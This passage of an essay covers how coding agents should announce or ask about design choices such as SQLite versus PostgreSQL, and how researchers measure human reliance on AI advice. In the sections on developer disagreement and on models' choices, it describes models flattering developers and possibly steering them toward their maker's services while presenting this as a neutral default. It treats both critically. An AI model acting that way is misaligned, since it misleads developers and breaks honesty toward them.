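For the new project, the agent could write, "I used SQLite because the shop has one server. If you plan to add more, PostgreSQL would be better." Like Fable 5's notes about Redis, this explains what would change the choice. Storing the price is a safe guess because the developer can delete the extra column if the shop needs only current prices, but a price that nobody recorded may be impossible to recover.

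Whether an agent should ask the developer or guess depends heavily on how long a wrong guess would take to fix. In an invented example, answering a question takes the developer two minutes, and replacing SQLite on the first day takes ten. Asking saves time on average only if the agent's guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. After a year of live orders, replacing SQLite might take two working days, or 960 minutes, and the threshold would fall to about 0.2%.

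The agent makes the choice on the first day whether or not it announces it, but an announcement lets the developer find out sooner if the choice was wrong. The announcement takes a few seconds to read, and the developer can correct the choice while it is still easy to change, so the agent can often announce a choice instead of asking about it. This doesn't help if the announcement is forty lines into a long summary, or if the step can't be undone.

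A question is also useful only if the person can answer it. The shop's owner may not know whether to use SQLite or PostgreSQL, but will know whether two branches need to take orders at the same time. An agent that asks about the branches can choose the database itself. The accountant in Anthropic's example could answer questions about the rules for the accounts, but not about Python.

Models don't necessarily identify which of their own choices need a mention. For example, OpenAI's spec forbids its models to pursue revenue for the company, including by recommending its paid services for that purpose. A model could follow this rule and still favour its maker's services because of its training, which is one possible explanation for models' biases about cloud services. It might then present the choice as an ordinary default.

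### When the developer disagrees

When a developer objects to a choice the model has made, the right response depends on what the objection is about. Suppose the model has copied each customer's city into the orders table and tells the developer that the table is no longer in third normal form. The developer replies, "Yes, it is." A short calculation shows that, under the shop's rules, it isn't, so if the model apologises and agrees, it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

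The developer might instead explain that the column records where each parcel went. The model should then change its answer, because the city depends on the order and not on the customer. Unlike repeating "yes, it is" more firmly, this explanation adds a fact about the shop that the first answer didn't take into account.

Suppose the model names the table `orders` and the developer prefers `purchases`. The model should rename it. Both names are clear, so the change doesn't make anything incorrect. But if the model adds that `purchases` was the better name, it is claiming something it has no reason to believe. It would presumably have praised `orders` if the developer had preferred that, so the developer learns nothing about the names from the praise.

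Flattery about a table's name does little harm. Flattery matters more if the developer insists on SQLite for a shop with ten servers and the model calls this an excellent choice, because the developer may take the answer as a second opinion and repeat it to colleagues. Under both companies' rules, the model can follow the developer's choice and still say it expects trouble when several servers try to save orders at once. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision. Askell and colleagues accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and they also tell Claude to avoid sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

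Facts can bear on even a small preference. If the developer wants to call a table `order`, the model should mention that this is a reserved word in SQL, the language for querying databases, so every query that uses the table would need quotation marks around the name. If the developer still prefers it, the model should use it.

When a choice involves a trade-off, the model can sometimes change its recommendation honestly. Suppose it recommended PostgreSQL because the shop might grow, and the developer replies that a simple setup matters more. The model can then recommend SQLite as the better fit for that priority, because the developer has now said how to weigh simplicity against room to grow. It would be untrue to add that PostgreSQL never had any advantage.

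OpenAI says that hints from the user can change some of its models' defaults, such as tone, while others, such as truthfulness, change only on an explicit instruction. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers the February 2025 version, thezvi lists stating assumptions and asking questions in the first group and avoiding sycophancy in the second. This seems right for the database, because a developer who writes "just get it working, I'm in a hurry" has hinted that the agent should ask fewer questions but hasn't asked it to pretend that SQLite will cope with ten servers.

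## Measuring reliance when no answer is wrong

A developer who accepts an agent's choice of SQLite without thinking about it may be relying on the agent too much, or may have more important things to do. Most measures of reliance compare people's decisions with a correct answer, but there is no single correct answer for a shop with one server where SQLite or another database would work.

### Answer, advice, answer again

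In the standard experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues consider the first answer essential, because without it a researcher can't tell whether the person followed the AI or already agreed with it.

In their own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was wrong about half of them. They left out the cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, and calculated two ratios from the rest:

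```
relative AI reliance   = switched to the correct advice
                         / began wrong and got correct advice

relative self-reliance = kept the correct answer
                         / began right and got incorrect advice
```

Suppose 60 developers each judge whether a function has a bug. Forty are wrong at first and then get correct advice. Thirty of them switch, so the first ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The other 20 are right at first and get incorrect advice. Twelve keep their answer, so the second ratio is 12/20, or 0.6. In the usual terms, the ten who kept a wrong answer under-relied on the AI, and the eight who gave up a right one over-relied on it.

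Neither ratio means much alone, because someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse. In the hotel experiment, people scored 0.30 and 0.72, so they mostly stuck to their first answers, right or wrong. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the scores were 0.39 and 0.69. The rise in the first ratio was borderline statistically significant, and the fall in the second could easily be due to chance.

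Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies used the "traditional" view, which compares the AI's advice with the person's final answer and leaves out their first answer. Another ten used the two ratios. The remaining two used the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person and also covers cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

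These views can classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose a developer wrongly thinks a function has no bug, the AI says the same, and the developer keeps that answer. Under the traditional view this is over-reliance, and under the dominance view it is "detrimental reliance", but the two ratios do not count it. A reader who compares over-reliance rates from two studies needs to know which view each study used.

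Twenty of the 22 studies mostly tested novices, often people paid to do small online tasks. Raees and Papangelis doubt that such results carry over to people doing their own work. This seems a serious problem for coding, because a professional can run the program or look at the project's history, which a participant judging a screenshot can't do.

### The ratios applied to the five kinds of question

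Now suppose 100 developers have to lay out the menu of five links. Fifty choose grid and 50 choose flexbox. A model then recommends flexbox to all of them, and 30 of the grid users switch. The first ratio counts only people who began with a wrong answer, and the second counts only people who got incorrect advice. Nobody here fits either description, so both ratios are zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Reporting them as 0 would be a mistake, because a score of 0 means that people failed every time.

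If a researcher asked three CSS experts to vote and treated the majority's choice as correct, the ratio would only measure how closely developers agree with those experts. With two votes for flexbox, the 20 developers who kept grid would count as under-relying on the model, even though they did nothing wrong.

The ratios do work for some of the other kinds of question:

| Kind of question | The model's advice | When the ratios work |
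|---|---|---|
| Checkable | A function that sorts dates | As soon as someone tests the function |
| Slow to check | "This design will make it easy to add a second currency" | After the shop has tried to add one |
| Underspecified | "03/04/2026 comes before 01/05/2026" | Once the researcher knows each person's date format |
| Trade-off | "Keep each exchange rate for an hour" | If each person has already said what matters more |
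| Matter of taste | "Use double quotation marks" | Never, unless the team has a convention |

When the choice is a trade-off, the same advice can be wrong for one user and right for another. Suppose 100 developers start by fetching exchange rates for every visitor, and the model advises them to keep each rate for an hour. Before the experiment, 50 said speed mattered most to their shop, and 50 said current prices did. After the advice, 35 of those who prioritized speed and 20 of those who prioritized current prices switch.

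By their own priorities, the developers in the first group began with the wrong choice and got good advice, and 35 of the 50 switched, so the first ratio is 0.7. Those in the second group began with the right choice and got bad advice, and 30 of the 50 kept their choice, so the second ratio is 0.6. A researcher who scored the advice as correct for everyone would report a single ratio of 55/100, which would hide the 20 developers who switched against their own priorities.

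Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had a similar problem in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, where they asked people to estimate the number of beans in a jar. For a jar of 403 chickpeas, a model's suggestion of 300 would help someone who first guessed 200 and harm someone who first guessed 390, so the researchers judged advice against each person's first guess. Their task was easier to score than the exchange rates, though, because everyone was trying to reach the same number.

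Scoring a trade-off this way requires asking developers about their priorities before they see the advice, because the advice can change those priorities. A developer who has just read that slow pages lose customers may say afterwards that speed always came first. Other developers will never have thought about their priorities, and for them the advice is neither right nor wrong until they decide what matters more.

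The slow-to-check question has a different difficulty. After two years, a team knows whether it was easy to add a second currency to the design it built, but not whether the rejected design would have made it easier. The team may therefore still not know which advice was correct.

### What researchers could measure instead

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the standard measures of reliance fail for language models. People use these models in long conversations, accept one part of an answer and reject another, and ask questions with no correct answer, such as how to handle a relationship or a career. Ibrahim and colleagues place programming among the fields with established standards of correctness. That is true of sorting dates, but the menu is more like career advice.

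One substitute is to measure influence, the difference that advice makes to what people choose. A researcher randomly splits people into two groups and gives only one of them the advice. If 80 of 100 people choose option A after a model recommends it, and 50 of 100 choose it without advice, the influence is 30 percentage points. The comparison group is needed because the 80% includes people who would have chosen A anyway. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a related measure, the switch fraction, the share of cases where someone changes their first answer to match the AI's.

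Influence can be measured without a correct answer, but it can't show whether people relied too much on the model. The extra 30 people may have learned something useful, given in to a confident tone, or not cared which option they chose and saved time by accepting the recommendation. Recommending option B to a third group would help distinguish these explanations. If 80 of that group choose B, people are probably following the recommendation whatever it is, and the company that trains the model can steer them. This would be worrying if the model also favoured its maker's own services.

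Researchers could also test whether people know that there was a choice. A reviewer lists the ten choices in a finished program that would take the most work to change. Without looking at the code, the developer names as many of them as they can and gives an alternative for each. Someone who does this for four choices scores 40%. The test has to avoid questions such as "Did you know you could have used PostgreSQL?", which give the answer away. The score depends on the reviewer's list, and a low score may be harmless. The accountant who knows the rules for the accounts but not Python would miss most of the technical choices and might not mind.

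Asking people how much they rely on the AI is easier, but it gives only a rough measure of their reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

A more demanding test is whether the developer can explain the choice or reverse it. The researcher asks why the program uses SQLite and what would be a good reason to replace it, then has the developer replace it and records the time and the mistakes. The explanation is the weaker evidence, because the developer may just repeat the model's reasons, which can convince people whether or not they are sound. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025)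 tested 308 people on difficult factual questions and found that explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect.

Reversing a choice is harder to fake, but the time it takes depends on the program and the tools as well as the person. Someone who knows nothing about databases may get an agent to replace SQLite in ten minutes, while an expert may need weeks to leave a cloud service they chose carefully. If the researcher forbids agents, the test measures a skill the developer may never need.

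Later regret is closer to what people care about. To measure it, a researcher can have developers write down their goals at the start, then ask six months later whether they met them and would make the same choice again. Ibrahim and colleagues propose definitions that also depend on outcomes. Relying on the model is appropriate if the person gets the outcome they wanted, and it is over-reliance if they don't. A person under-relies if they fail without the model when they could have succeeded only by relying on it.

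The definition of over-reliance is incomplete because, unlike the definition of under-reliance, it doesn't include whether the person would have succeeded without the model. For example, a developer who used a model's layout for a lamp shop's page would count as having over-relied on the model even if the shop closed because nobody wanted its lamps.

Outcomes also depend on luck. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu quote an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person who follows the AI has made a sensible decision, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. The developer's lack of regret is also weak evidence about the menu, because both versions work and the developer will probably never see the other one.

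The last substitute comes from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in which Askell and colleagues write that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". In their example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so relying on Claude is fine, but this changes if the person has said they want to improve. A shop owner and a student on a CSS course could accept the same flexbox rule, and only the student might later regret it.

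The constitution offers this as guidance for Claude's behaviour, but a researcher could turn it into a measure. The developer would see a list of 20 choices that the model made, with the alternatives and their likely consequences, and mark the ones they would rather have made themselves. If they mark the same three straight away and again a month later, they relied too much on the model for those three. The list can include matters of taste, because the developer can judge who should have made a choice even when it has no right answer.

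This test has weaknesses too. People tend to defend what they already have, and their answers will depend on how attractively the researcher describes the alternatives. A developer who has seen only model-made pages for years may endorse them because they can't think of anything else. Still, the test seems the best of these measures for judging one person's reliance, because it separates a developer who chose to delegate from one who never noticed there was a choice. Influence is a more practical measure of a model's effect on thousands of people.

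### Experiments on subjective advice

In 2019, the evidence suggested that people were reluctant to take advice from algorithms on subjective matters. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports six experiments with over 56,000 participants. In one, people saw online advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% clicked on the human's advertisement and 1.6% on the algorithm's. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

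Reliance depended on how people perceived a task as well as on the task itself. In another experiment, participants could use an algorithm to predict the value of a stock index. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.22 when the researchers described share prices as the product of feelings and intuition, and 0.41 when they described prices as depending on numerical indicators. The difference almost disappeared among people who had read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions.

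A stock index will have a definite value tomorrow, however anyone describes it. Castelo and colleagues were therefore studying whether a question *seems* subjective, which is separate from whether it has a right answer. A developer could confuse the two by treating the alignment of the seven cards as a matter of taste or the layout of the five links as a technical question.

People may not show the same reluctance when they judge finished answers. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants didn't systematically prefer the human answers.

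People don't necessarily want an adviser to agree with them, either. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people answered a questionnaire about their values and then read advice on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another gave reasons based on the same values but recommended the opposite option. A third recommended the favoured option, but for reasons the person cared less about.

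When choosing an adviser to ask, 40% of the time people picked the one who shared their values but made the opposite recommendation. They picked the adviser who agreed with them on both 31% of the time, and the third adviser 29% of the time. They may have wanted to hear the other side from someone who cared about the same things. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire and never asked people what they would do, so some may have picked this adviser because they agreed with the recommendation.

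The preference disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. People also declined to use any adviser more often as the AI's role grew: in 12% of choices when it would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. Coding agents act for their users, so a developer who is happy to ask a model about databases may still not want an agent to install one.

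*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in experiments that AI advice made people's choices more alike. This is surprising because the AI tended to support whatever each person already favoured, which should push people apart. The paper attributes the result to people expecting some flattery and allowing for it. Part of the effect was ordinary learning, since answers to objective questions converged more when the AI mentioned a number close to the correct one. Answers can therefore become more alike because more of them are right, and researchers need a question with no right answer to rule this out.

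*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) comes closer to that. AI agents chose between pairs of Facebook pages on behalf of 1,000 users, and they picked more popular, less distinctive pages than the ones the users had actually liked. The effect size was 0.21, which is conventionally considered small, and it fell to 0.08 when the agent knew some facts about the user, such as age, gender and ten pages they liked. A model that has read a project's code might similarly make less generic choices than one that has only the request.

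Advice may also make people less willing to leave a question open. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), showing people AI advice reduced how often they withheld judgment by about 33 percentage points. It also lowered their accuracy by about 20 points when nothing was at stake and 13 when something was. Those questions had correct answers, but if the same happens with matters of taste, developers who would have said "I don't mind" may adopt a preference from the model.

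### Is "over-reliance" the wrong word?

There is a good case against using the word "overreliance" for the menu of five links, because it suggests a mistake that nobody can point to. It also suggests a remedy that could do harm. Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people more careful with a model's advice: a warning to check it, highlighting of uncertain words, and hints in place of a direct answer. These tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad, and people took significantly longer when given hints. When no advice is bad, such measures can't prevent any mistakes, so they would mostly slow people down.

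Ibrahim and colleagues use "over-reliance" more broadly, to include "inappropriately delegating decisions", which could cover a developer who lets a model make every design choice. This broader use is reasonable, but someone still has to say what makes delegating a decision inappropriate when every option works.

The developer may lose a choice they would have liked to make. The bakery owner with the green tiles had their own taste, and a cream page doesn't express it, even if the page works well. Only people who have a preference, or would have formed one, lose something this way. The reflection test is a fair way to find them.

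Another is lost understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from overdependence, a habit of letting the model replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other, so a developer could accept a thousand good suggestions and still become unable to judge the next one. Ibrahim and colleagues are less worried about narrow losses, such as slower mental arithmetic among people with calculators, because calculators are reliable and mistakes usually matter little. Forgetting how to spell `justify-content` is a loss of that kind. No longer noticing that a page's columns ought to line up is more serious, because the developer needs that ability to check the model's work.

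Raees and Papangelis note that studies of reliance rarely measure the loss of skills. A researcher could measure it by having developers lay out a page without AI every few months, and comparing those who delegate most of their layouts with those who don't. But developers who were already losing interest in CSS might delegate more, so a fair test would have to assign people to the groups at random.

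Uniformity is harder to blame on any one person. In the example where advice raises the share choosing option A from 50% to 80%, the chance that two randomly chosen people make the same choice rises from 50% to 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), though both may be content with their choice. Passi and colleagues describe a study in which people who used a language model to ghostwrite advertisements stayed close to its first drafts and produced less varied copy.

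More uniformity can be an advantage. Four developers on one team work faster if they lay out menus the same way, and a new colleague learns the code sooner. Four competing bakeries, though, gain nothing from having the same homepage. If thousands of shops choose the same database, its developers will find more of its bugs, but a serious flaw will affect all those shops at once.

The main reply to these concerns is that deciding everything oneself has drawbacks too. If an agent's program contains 60 open choices, a developer who spends three minutes on each will need three hours, and most of the choices would make no noticeable difference. The developer may be tired by the fortieth and approve the rest without reading them. Some decisions would also be worse. For example, a beginner who designs the database alone may well store each customer's city in three places.

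The developer could instead examine the ten choices that would be hardest to undo, which takes half an hour, and leave the other 50 to the agent. This protects the database and the record of past prices, and the developer learns something about both. But it doesn't reduce uniformity, because colours and typefaces are easy to change and so would be left to the agent. A bakery that wants to look different from its competitors has to add them to the list, even though no test would fail if it left them out.
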